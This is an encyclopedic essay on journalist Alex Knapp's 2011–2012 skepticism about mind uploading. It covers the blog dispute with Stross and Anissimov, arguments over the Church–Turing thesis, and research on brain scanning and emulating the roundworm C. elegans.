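# Alex Knapp's skepticism about mind uploading and whole-brain emulation

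## Knapp's part in the 2011 argument over uploading

Alex Knapp is a journalist who wrote Robot Overlords, a blog at Forbes. In June 2011 he joined an argument among bloggers, novelists and AI researchers over whether machines would surpass human intelligence and whether people would one day live on as software. Knapp doubted that either would happen. He returned to the subject on 4 May 2012 in a Forbes column, "Why Your Brain Isn't A Computer".

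Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Its advocates have imagined scanning a brain and destroying it in the process, scanning it and leaving it intact, or surgically replacing its parts with artificial ones a few at a time. Most of these schemes depend on whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it detailed enough to behave as the original would. The usual starting point is the connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, quoted in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), defined it as a complete wiring diagram. In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took up the disputed question of whether a wiring diagram would be enough.

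The singularity is a predicted period of very rapid change brought about by machines more intelligent than people. Most of the dispute in 2011 concerned a version called a hard take-off, in which a machine about as clever as a person redesigns itself, the improved machine does the same, and its makers soon cannot keep up. Uploading is relevant because emulating a brain is one way to get such a machine. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes developing intelligent algorithms by hand from replicating a human brain in great detail. A person could think one approach hopeless and the other merely slow, but the people arguing in 2011 did not always distinguish the two.

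### Stross's essay

The British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross started the argument with an essay called "Three arguments against the singularity", which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought to a wider audience on 22 June. Readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept writing to him as though he believed in the singularity, and he wanted to correct them. He summed up his view by saying that Santa Claus doesn't exist, in CodeProject's copy of the essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*.

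The long version covered superintelligent AI, uploading, and the idea that people already live in a simulation. Stross thought superintelligent AI unlikely because it would first require human-equivalent AI, which he also thought unlikely. He argued that human intelligence grew out of human physiology and lasted because it helped primates survive. He also argued that nobody paying for a machine wants one that sleeps for a third of the day, sulks, or has plans of its own, so builders would leave those traits out. He expected machines that attend closely to people's needs and have no wish to improve themselves.

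He was much milder about uploading. He called it "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist", meaning someone who believes the mind is separate from the body. He said he could not prove it wouldn't work, since that would mean proving the impossibility of something very complicated that nobody had really tried, and he allowed that "we may eventually see mind uploading". But he thought a working upload would contradict religious belief in an immortal soul, and he predicted a holy war before the practice became widespread. He also suspected that the mind would be easier to transfer than the body and its interactions with its surroundings, because human minds evolved to live in bodies and would keep wanting to return to something like the real world. He advised only that it would be unwise to live as if uploading, or the rest of it, would arrive in his lifetime.

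These doubts are mostly about how people would receive uploading and what use they could make of it, rather than whether engineers could do it. The economist Robin Hanson complained of this in his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Stross on Singularity*. He pointed out that even if plain, unmodified uploads might fare badly against better-designed minds, that leaves open whether uploads would come before powerful hand-coded AI and how long they would dominate if they did. He could not tell whether Stross disagreed much with the singularity's fans. A commenter on Hanson's post then quoted Stross as saying "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and that he was tired of the cheerleaders.

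The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis thought the essay conceded too much. After reading the words "not obviously impossible", she promptly reprinted her 2009 Astrogator's Logs article against uploading, *Ghost in the Shell*, in which she called the transfer of a mind to a new container intrinsically impossible. Her argument, unlike Knapp's, concerned whether the original person would survive.

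### Anissimov, Knapp and "magical thinking"

Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to make superintelligent machines safe, wrote the first rebuttal to Stross. A critic at The New Atlantis dated the rebuttal to the Wednesday, which would make it 22 June, and quoted its more combative lines. Stross had suggested that societies might restrict research on conscious machines. Anissimov answered that governments were "not going to stop us", and that he and his allies wanted AIs that would bootstrap themselves to a higher level, whether or not Stross wanted them.

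Paul Graham Raven followed the dispute on his science-fiction and futurism blog, Futurismic. His post *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), with the posts and comments around it, is the best single record of the argument. Raven quotes a passage from Anissimov's rebuttal that describes Stross as one of the only non-religious thinkers who believed human-level AI to be impossible, though Stross had written "unlikely". The error matters because Anissimov is also the only source for what Knapp wrote about uploading.

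Knapp (2011) joined the argument on 23 June with *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* He wrote that Stross's three arguments were worth exploring and that he would also address some of the backlash against them. This first part would deal with human-level intelligence. "Over the next two days, I'll cover the other two," he wrote, meaning uploading and simulation. Knapp took up uploading because it was one of Stross's three topics.

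Anissimov seems to have argued that engineers could work around the gaps in what anyone knows about human thought. Knapp called this "just magical thinking". He said that much of how people think is unknown, and that nobody can yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence. He added that apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots can reason to some degree, but that their intelligence differs sharply from ours in kind, not in level. This example is relevant to general claims that machines will climb a single scale of intelligence, but much less relevant to emulation, because an emulation would copy a human brain and so, if it worked at all, would have human intelligence.

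Ben Goertzel replied in the comments under Knapp's column. He had a stake in the debate. That same month, Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced him as chairman of the transhumanist group Humanity+, head of the AI company Novamente and leader of OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad, human-like ability. Anissimov replied on his own site, applauding what Raven called Goertzel's "scolding". He set out some Bayesian models of the brain, in which it weighs evidence by the rules of probability, and urged Knapp and Stross to cheer on the incremental effort. Raven concluded that people in AI speculation take the phrase "magical thinking" very personally. Knapp apologised for the phrase, but there is no sign that he withdrew the argument.

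Raven also called that argument "neurological exceptionalism", which he explained as the theory that human consciousness emerges from having a human body and is too complex for pure hardware to replicate. That definition goes well beyond the passage he was discussing, where Knapp pleads ignorance of how thinking works and never mentions bodies. Stross made the argument from embodiment, and Andreadis made a different form of it.

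A second round followed over the weekend, and Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* preserves some of it. Anissimov now argued that people are so bad at probability that they could learn a lot from even a stupid AI. They treat an event with a base rate of about 0.00001 per cent, such as a fatal air crash, as though it were thousands of times more likely, whereas a designer could build a machine that obeyed the rules of probability by nature. Knapp replied that this missed his point. He agreed that computers could complement people by becoming good at what people do badly, and said he had been arguing that "the whole time", but he questioned the scientific basis for AGI. He wrote that nobody knows how intelligence works in the human brain, so the chance of designing an artificial intelligence is "pretty small".

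This is the clearest statement of Knapp's position in 2011, and it concerns design. Emulation appeals to its supporters largely because it promises to avoid the need for design. They expect a faithful enough copy of the parts and their connections to reproduce the mechanism, whether or not anyone understands it. Knapp could have answered that nobody can tell which parts to copy without understanding what they do. That answer would be reasonable, but it needs further argument, and the column on uploading was the natural place for it.

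### A convert who changed his mind

Knapp had not always been a skeptic. In the comments at Futurismic, where the speakers can be identified because they call each other Alex and Michael, he explained that he became interested in the singularity when he wrote a law school paper on its legal implications. At the time he was "totally sold on Kurzweil", the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books did most to popularise the idea. But the more he learned about neuroscience and programming, "the more ridiculous it seemed". He thought it would be cool to have AGI, but he would be rather surprised to get it.

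Knapp did not say which findings had changed his mind, so the story is more useful as background on him than as evidence for his view. It does show that he once found the case for uploading persuasive, which makes it harder to attribute his skepticism to distaste or unfamiliarity with the arguments.

"To me, the Singularity is modern-day alchemy," he concluded. Raven noticed that the comparison is more favorable than it sounds, since alchemy was a fumbling early science that led to a real one. Physicists did eventually turn one element into another, by means no alchemist could have guessed. If uploading is like alchemy in that respect, its present advocates may be right that it can be done but wrong about nearly everything else.

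### The galactic empire

Anissimov then joined the thread to disagree with Raven, who had written that he got no sense that Stross or Knapp wanted AI to be impossible. He cited "Knapp's post on mind uploading", in which, he said, Knapp predicted that a galactic empire would rise and fall before anyone simulated the human brain. Anissimov thought this "pretty hyperbolic".

The only reported claim from Knapp's uploading column, a prediction involving a galactic empire, comes from a paraphrase by Anissimov, an opponent, in a comment thread. The paraphrase may not be accurate, because people were reading each other hastily that week. Anissimov had just turned Stross's "unlikely" into "impossible". Raven, who had no side to defend, had misdescribed Andreadis in the post above the thread, and apologised after she wrote in to say that she did not think consciousness impossible in a machine. But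 Knapp replied directly to Anissimov's comment and did not disown the prediction, so he probably wrote something close to it. It is unclear whether he meant it as a forecast, and the mention of a galactic empire suggests he may have been joking.

Knapp disputed the motive, telling Anissimov, "It's not a question of wanting." He pointed to the physical laws that govern the universe and said that "as we understand them, the promises of the Singularity are unlikely". He added that he would also love to travel in a time-travelling phone box, but that the laws of physics most likely prevent it.

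Anissimov replied that Knapp had invoked no physical laws. As he read it, Knapp's argument was that people barely understand the brain today, which Knapp took as evidence that AI would not be built for over a million years. Anissimov got that figure by taking the galactic empire literally. Ships moving from star to star at about a tenth of the speed of light would need roughly a million years to cross a galaxy some 100,000 light-years wide.

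Anissimov had the better of this exchange, though his arithmetic is beside the point and he switched between comments from simulating a brain to building AI. Knapp's column on AI had mentioned one physical obstacle, the approaching end of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But that limits one way of making chips and doesn't show that a law of nature forbids emulating a brain. The comparison with a time machine is poor for the same reason, because travel into the past is hard to reconcile with well-tested physics, and Knapp never named a similar problem for emulation. His other argument, from ignorance, is sounder but proves less. If nobody knows how the brain produces thought, then confident dates for uploading are worth little, and so are confident predictions that it is a million years away.

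None of the contemporary replies gathered here quotes Knapp on uploading. Kyle Munkittrick, summing up the dispute for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on 28 June, put Knapp among the skeptics but paraphrased him only on AI, as arguing that computers excel at particular kinds of thinking and at assisting people, but that no machine intelligence would be independent, self-motivated or rounded enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Other arguments circulating at the time can't be assumed to be Knapp's. In January, for instance, Futurismic (2011) had discussed an essay claiming that small errors in models of nerves would snowball in a simulated brain as they do in long-range weather forecasts, but nothing ties Knapp to that essay.

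This account therefore rests on the opening of his AI column, the passages from it that other bloggers reproduced, his comments under Raven's "Singularity beef" post, and a comment on Anissimov's site that Raven copied out. No text of the uploading column turned up, and the column on simulation is known only from his promise to write it. For the 2012 column, this account relies on published replies rather than Knapp's text. It is therefore unclear whether he thought uploading impossible or only very remote, how finely he believed a model would have to copy the brain, and whether he ever asked if the upload would be the same person. If Anissimov reported him even roughly right, Knapp was far more pessimistic about the prospects for uploading than the novelist he set out to defend.

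## Whether a mind can run on something other than a brain

Knapp argued in 2011 that nobody understands human thought well enough to reproduce it, and in 2012 that brains and computers work differently. A complete theory of thought would answer the first argument but not the second.

### The argument from ignorance

Bloggers copied out enough of the 2011 column on AI to reconstruct its reasoning:

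1. Much of how people think is unknown.
2. Nobody can build a machine that matches human thought without first understanding human thought.
3. That understanding is centuries away.
4. So human-level AI is centuries away.

Knapp wrote that people are "only just beginning to understand" what intelligence, consciousness and sentience are. He called this "a fundamental limitation" on AI and said he expected it to last for centuries. The second premise is a reconstruction. Knapp does not state it in the copied passages, but his conclusion doesn't follow without something like it.

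Anissimov attacked that premise. "Did we need to copy a bird to produce flight?" he asked, and he asked the same about fish and submarines, and about horses and cars. He wrote that if Knapp and Stross thought true intelligence required an exact copy of a human brain, they were being "anthropocentric in the extreme". Knapp had asked for understanding rather than copying, but the analogy also counts against that requirement. The Wright brothers flew without fully understanding how birds fly, though they had to work out a good deal about lift and control.

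Alexander Kruel, who commented on several posts in the dispute, answered that nobody doubted this. He objected that a possibility in principle is a long way from a working machine. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and would need unlimited computing power. Kruel thought that usefully approximating AIXI would be much harder than understanding human intelligence. Another commenter replied that he was underrating the theory behind AIXI, and that it had practical as well as theoretical importance. Kruel likewise argued that showing that "in some abstract sense you can simulate every physical process" does not let anyone upload themselves into the Matrix.

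Knapp was right about uploading. In AI, engineers later made enormous progress without deliberately approximating AIXI or working out how people think. Knapp's own examples are a good measure of that progress.

### Chess, *Jeopardy!* and learning

Knapp described chess computers as "chess-solving machines" that were better than people at tactics but "woefully deficient at strategy", which he said was why grandmasters still won or drew games against them. This was out of date when he wrote it. Computers have played at superhuman levels for decades, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), which reported that the engine LeelaKnightOdds had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz games despite starting each one a knight down. Leela Chess Zero, the project behind the engine, reported in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that people who started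 with an extra rook won only when they played at 97 per cent accuracy or better, as measured by a rival engine. By March 2026, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), it was inviting the public to play against the engine without either of its knights.

Games at odds are poor evidence about strategy, because the engine tends to win them by keeping the board chaotic until its opponent overlooks something. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied strategy more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. One grandmaster solved none of four positions whose solution depended on one of AlphaZero's strategic plans, then solved two of four after studying examples.

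Knapp also discussed Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. He thought its main advantage was speed on the buzzer, and he noticed that it did worse as the questions became more abstract. He wrote that computers in general were good at calculation and memory, much weaker than people at recognising patterns and parsing ambiguity, and no good at learning. That was a fair description of most software in 2011. In late 2026, AI systems interpret images and speech and answer abstract, ambiguous questions in ordinary language. His remark about learning is now the least accurate, since engineers produce nearly all such systems by training them on examples.

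The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. Engineers built machines that plan, read and converse without first explaining how people do these things. Often they can't explain how the machines do them either, and Schut and colleagues had to invent a method to extract what AlphaZero had learned. Much about human thought is still unknown, so Knapp's first premise has held up much better than the forecast he drew from it.

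### Why the bird analogy does not help uploading

None of this shows that anyone can emulate a brain. An engineer trains a program by adjusting it to improve its score on some measure, such as winning games or predicting the next word, and can accept any internal arrangement that scores well. But someone building an upload has to reproduce the arrangement that already exists in one person's brain, including that person's memories.

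Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set a similar standard in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They say an "individual brain emulation" must keep most of the memories and skills of the brain it copies, and its activity must resemble that brain's more than any other's. An AI could be far more intelligent than its makers and meet none of these requirements.

Sandberg and Bostrom had a different answer to Knapp's second premise, one that does apply to uploading. They distinguished knowing why a piece of cortex is organised in a certain way from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. They hypothesised that an emulation requires only the second kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If the brain combines separate features into a single concept through synchronised oscillations, for example, a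 correct simulation of the neurons would produce those oscillations whether or not its builders knew what they were for. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might learn all the parts and interactions and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

But they also wrote that "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers need theories to tell which data are relevant, and some knowledge of the brain's large-scale behaviour to check whether a simulation is working. This supports a narrower version of Knapp's argument. Researchers could emulate a brain without a theory of thought, but they would have to understand its components well enough to model them and to notice when the model is wrong. That is a serious obstacle, though it doesn't imply a delay of centuries.

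Sandberg and Bostrom also thought in 2008 that emulation had a better-defined goal than AI, whose researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. AI has still advanced much faster, so a method that improves with more data and computing power evidently matters more than a well-defined goal.

### The substrate argument

A substrate is the physical material on which a mind or a computation runs. The mathematician Richard Elwes replied to Knapp's "Why Your Brain Isn't A Computer" on 8 May 2012, four days after it appeared, when Kruel pointed it out to him. As Elwes (2012), in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, quotes and describes it, the column contains this argument:

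1. The brain "isn't structured like a Turing machine".
2. Electric circuits "simply function differently" from electrochemical ones.
3. Computers have separate software and hardware, and the human brain does not.
4. So the brain is not a computer, and the two may have different capabilities.

Elwes objected that Knapp had dismissed the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that whatever can be computed by any means can be computed by a Turing machine. He said he wasn't trying to settle whether the brain is a computer.

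In the 1930s Alan Turing described an imaginary device that moves along a paper tape, reads the symbol on each square and follows fixed rules about what to write and where to go next. Alonzo Church was working on the lambda calculus, an entirely different-looking notation in which one calculates by repeated substitution. The two systems turned out to compute exactly the same things, and so did a third, recursion. Elwes added cellular automata, neural networks, genetic algorithms and logic circuits to the list. He also included quantum computers, which may do some calculations faster but can't do any that are essentially new.

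Systems with such different structures can match each other because one can work through a description of another. In some grids of cells, for example, all the cells change at the same instant, each according to the state of its neighbours. A Turing machine does one thing at a time, so it cannot update every cell at once, but it can keep a copy of the old grid, work out each cell's new state in turn, and then replace the old grid. The result is the same, only slower. When Knapp says the brain isn't structured like a Turing machine, Elwes answers, "well, no, and neither are lambda calculus, cellular automata, and the rest", and adds that his phone doesn't look much like a Turing machine either. He also says that nobody has to build in the division between software and hardware at the start, because it comes from the ability of sufficiently complex systems to emulate one another.

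Other writers have made much the same reply. Shallit (2016), in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*, answered a similar essay by the psychologist Robert Epstein by imagining a man who hears of a flying machine, asks what kind of feathers it has, and declares that it cannot fly when he learns it has none. The bird analogy suits this argument better than it suited Anissimov's, because this dispute is about materials. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, agrees that people can make genuine computers out of virtually anything. He adds that, without some empirical test for what counts as computing, whether a brain computes remains a matter of perspective.

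### The limits of Elwes's reply

Elwes shows that Knapp's conclusion does not follow from a difference in structure, but not that the Church–Turing thesis covers the brain. In the 1930s Church and Turing were studying what a person could work out by rote with pencil and paper. The agreement between their systems is good evidence about that, but treating it as evidence about what every possible machine can do is arguably a fallacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that applying the thesis to neural activity requires first showing that neural activity is computable, which the thesis itself can't help establish. Elwes's list doesn't establish it either, because it includes only systems that people already regarded as computing.

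Elwes did leave room for the brain to be an exception. He gave four positions that a person could hold, numbered from zero:

0. The human mind is computable.
1. It requires an extra metaphysical ingredient.
2. It is a hypercomputer, meaning that it computes things no Turing machine can.
3. It relies in an essential way on a process that is not computable, by which he meant some inherent randomness.

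He ranked them 0, 3, 1, 2 from most to least likely, so he thought the mind was probably computable, and that if it wasn't, randomness was the most likely reason. He had doubts about hypercomputers, but said that if one exists anywhere, the brain is an obvious place to look.

None of the alternatives to position 0 closely matches what Elwes quotes from Knapp, who doesn't appeal to souls, randomness or superhuman powers of calculation. Knapp's remarks fit better with a possibility Piccinini describes, that the brain doesn't compute at all. Some mechanisms compute and others, such as stomachs, don't, and only empirical research can establish which kind the brain is. Piccinini noted that much of the most rigorous theoretical neuroscience at the time explained what neurons do without using the idea of computation.

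Even if Knapp is right about that, it isn't an objection to emulation. Meteorologists simulate the weather on computers, although the weather isn't a computer. Emulation requires only that a computer can calculate what the brain would do, closely enough for the purpose.

### Computable, conscious, feasible

Whether a computer can calculate what a brain does depends on physics. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed roughly that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, for instance, showed in 1981 that waves obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and later reach one that isn't computable. Nobody knows whether such a starting state can occur in nature. Piccinini sees little reason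 to think that brains have access to the exotic physics that hypercomputer designs rely on.

The mathematical physicist John Baez raised more ordinary difficulties in the first comment under Elwes's post. If known physics is about right, he wrote, a Turing machine can't simulate a brain exactly, because physical quantities vary continuously and the machine works with discrete symbols. It can approximate them, but people must then decide how close is close enough. Brains also interact with bodies and surroundings, which introduces some randomness. Baez guessed that many small fluctuations grow until they are noticeable, as they do in the weather.

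Sandberg and Bostrom accepted most of this and set a less demanding goal. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a model's behaviour will diverge from that of the brain it copies. But a living brain keeps thinking despite being full of noise. If the model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour will be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This is a sensible standard, since a stray fluctuation that changes someone's next thought doesn't turn them into someone else. It also greatly weakens Elwes's third position, because engineers can supply a computer with random numbers, from a physical source if necessary.

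An emulation might meet that standard and still have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle said that a digital computer could "demonstrably" simulate the brain's operations, but he is best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom also separate behavior from experience. They hold that an emulation could do a person's job and pass for that person in conversation without requiring strong metaphysical assumptions. For it to have the same kind of experiences, the same mental state would have to be possible in different physical materials. They thought that apparent success would be persuasive evidence that it is. That seems too generous, because a faithful emulation of a conscious person would report being conscious whether or not it was. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, still count consciousness among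 the things a computational theory must accommodate.

The difference between electric and electrochemical circuits could matter most here. If experience depends on the chemistry itself rather than on the pattern of activity it supports, a silicon copy could behave exactly like the original and feel nothing. Knapp may have had this in mind, but in the words Elwes quotes he was comparing how circuits function.

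Even a computable brain might be impractical to compute, because real computers, unlike Turing's imaginary machine, have limited memory and time. Sandberg and Bostrom make this point when they introduce the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which they call the basis for brain emulation. Knapp's 2011 remark about Moore's law and his point that general-purpose quantum computers were not coming soon concern speed and cost, not whether a brain is computable.

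Elwes and Knapp disagreed about what the Church-Turing thesis implies, but both thought reverse-engineering the human brain was a remote goal. Elwes compared talk of it to "a toddler planning a manned expedition to Mars" and suggested first learning to cross the room without falling over. His remark is closer to Knapp's 2011 argument, that people know too little about the brain, than to the argument about circuits that Elwes was answering. The 2011 argument is also the stronger of the two against uploading.

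## How much of the brain an emulation must copy

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what it would take to emulate a human brain. The answer depends mostly on how much of the brain's detail the model has to copy, and nobody there could say for certain. No quotation from Knapp about neurons, biochemistry or connectomes has been found, beyond his remark about electrochemical circuits, so the biological case against uploading has to come from other people.

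### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the scan to destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it with chemicals or freeze it, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, probably with an electron microscope. Software would then trace the neurons from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It would also identify each cell's type and estimate quantities such as the strength of each connection. A computer would then run the model, joined to a simulated body and surroundings so that it had something to sense and act on.

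"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists eleven levels of detail for a brain model. Level 3 represents whole populations of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 represents each neuron and when it fires. Level 5 divides every neuron into small compartments and tracks the voltage, ions and ion channels (the pores that let ions through) in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, level 7 adds proteins, and level 10 follows single molecules. A more detailed model needs less theory but more computing power.

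Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller and still work as the original does. They call this scale separation. Computers have this property, since an emulator can track the bits in an old machine's memory and ignore the currents in its wires, but turbulent fluids don't. Brains may or may not have it, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

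In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, where the model tracks the states and positions of protein complexes.

### From operations to dates

The estimate for level 5 shows how the roadmap gets its dates. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Updating a compartment takes roughly 1,000 arithmetical operations, and the computer does this 10,000 times for each simulated second. So a real-time emulation needs 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second.

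Their two main estimates were that computing was getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, based on supercomputers, or every 6.4 years, based on ordinary machines. Level 3 needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which they expected a million dollars to buy by 2008 on the faster trend and by 2023 on the slower one. Level 5 needs ten million times as much, or seven more tenfold steps. Those steps would take about 26 years on the faster trend, reaching level 5 in about 2033, and about 45 years on the slower one, reaching it in 2068.

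| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory, terabytes | Year a million dollars buys the processing power (faster / slower trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, ions and channels within neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6 | Neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 / 2087 |
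| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 / 2201 |

The figures are rough. The inputs given for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, though a tenfold error changes the estimated date by only four to six years. Choosing the wrong level can cause a much larger error, since level 6 requires a thousand times as much computing power as level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough, "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century". On the slower hardware trend, that requires a budget of about a billion dollars, which moves the projected date from 2068 to 2049. These dates cover only hardware. Their roadmap doesn't calculate how long neuroscientists will need to learn how the components behave, and they said that money is less effective at closing gaps in understanding than at fixing shortages of computers. They also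 left open how much of a neuron's function anyone can deduce from a picture of it.

### Myers and the dying brain

The biologist PZ Myers thought the scanning stage was hopeless. He had prepared zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long for the electron microscope, and in 2012 he wrote that even specimens that small degenerate while the fixative takes effect. Slamming tissue against a block cooled with liquid helium is quicker, but it preserves the tissue very well only to a depth of about five microns. A scan of a 1.5-kilogram human brain would therefore record dying cells.

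Myers also asked what the scan was supposed to measure. His list included the chemical marks on the DNA in every nucleus, scarce molecules in every dendritic spine (the tiny bumps where many synapses sit), and the concentration of every ion in every compartment. He knew of no fixative that preserved all this. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), an unsigned rebuttal, quotes the list.

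Myers was answering a blogger, Chris Hallquist, who had recommended the roadmap. Myers said he had read it, and it was his main target. But he also ridiculed a passage about running uploaded minds at higher speeds, which came from a different paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". He objected that timing matters in the brain and that nobody can simply speed it up. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that a simulation's surroundings can speed up by the same factor as the brain in it, which answers most of the objection.

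According to the rebuttal, Myers attacked only one of eleven levels of detail. This objection is partly fair, and nobody at the workshop is on record as asking for the state of every nucleus. But level 5 requires the types and states of ion channels, and level 6 requires chemical concentrations, so the workshop's preferred range includes much of what Myers said a scan would lose.

Sandberg and Bostrom had anticipated some of this. They expected a scan to miss ongoing electrical activity and perhaps calcium levels and diffusing chemicals, and guessed that the upload would forget the time just before the scan. They pointed out that people whose brain activity stopped in cold water have recovered and were still themselves. This is good evidence that a person survives the loss of ongoing activity, but weaker evidence about chemical fixation, because the proteins in a chilled brain stay in place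 and can start working again.

Myers has turned out to be wrong about wiring. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth described a method that runs a fixative through the blood vessels before cooling the brain below −130°C. Its developers reported well-preserved structure across whole rabbit and pig brains, and Hayworth could trace the neurons in samples he imaged himself. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers have also imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, Myers's own research animal, several times in enough detail to see synapses. These results don't show whether preserved tissue keeps enough of the chemistry.

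### Reading function from structure

Even a perfect wiring map would show only that one neuron connects to another, not necessarily how strongly, with what chemical effect, or how the connection changes with use. Myers returned to this point on Freethought Blogs in 2015, comparing it to genetics. He wrote that biologists can read the order of the letters in a genome very well, but that explaining how those letters produce a cell is a different problem, which listing the parts won't solve.

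Michael Hendricks, who studies roundworms, had written that a map of connections is not enough to simulate a nervous system. Hayworth replied that the missing information doesn't all have to come from the scanned brain. He agreed that too little was known about how the worm's neurons and synapses function, but said that decades of "side" experiments would supply that knowledge. Researchers would study each type of neuron in other animals or tissue samples to learn how it behaves. They would then recognise neurons of that type in a scan by their shape and fill in their properties. The scan would also show the synapses, whose appearance gives some indication of their strength.

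Hayworth offered the retina as an example. Biologists know enough about its cell types to have simulated retinas for two decades. He thought they could tell from a sufficiently detailed scan whether a given cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its patch of vision.

The plan works for features that cells of the same type share. An upload also needs the features peculiar to one person, including what that person has learned. Side experiments on other brains can help researchers recognise these features but can't supply them. Hendricks replied with a case where recognition might fail. When roundworms learn to avoid a taste, a particular form of insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. He knew of no evidence that the synapses change shape, though as far as he knew nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

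Robert McIntyre, another commenter, thought Hendricks was using "connectome" to mean a diagram of dots and lines, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images of the tissue. That difference explains much of their disagreement, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the receptor, because if learning moves a molecule without leaving a visible trace, Hayworth's richer connectome would not include the change either.

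In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg, one participant argued that a scan can ignore most of the cell outside its membranes and synapses, because the processing happens there. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse little further than across a synapse. Any other signal must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. But the same speaker called it a "highly unwarranted leap" to conclude that the shapes and connections of the membranes are enough, because dozens of kinds of protein in them may affect how a neuron behaves. The speaker put the chance that these proteins will delay uploading at about 70 per cent, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will do so at about 30 per cent.

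This argument works well for quick reactions but is weaker for moods and learning, where slow chemistry matters. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it was probably crucial to model every chemical that modulates neurons. According to Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever*, Sebastian Seung, an advocate of connectomics, suggested that capturing signals outside synapses might even require simulating every atom, which he considered out of the question. The roadmap includes a less computationally demanding alternative, a grid that tracks how concentrations spread, and nothing about diffusion obviously rules it out.

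### The worm

The best test so far is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware can run a simulation of it. Yet no one has emulated the worm, which implies that a wiring map and a fast computer are not enough.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls. Its neurons drive its muscles, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons get no feedback from the body. Scientists have recorded directly from only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the modellers estimated many values from related channels in other species.

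BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does better. It models 136 of the neurons at roughly level 5, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. Signals travel both ways between the neurons and the body, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. The modellers checked five of their neurons against electrical recordings. They had no such measurements for the synapses, so they used an optimisation program to find properties that reproduced the activity seen in living worms.

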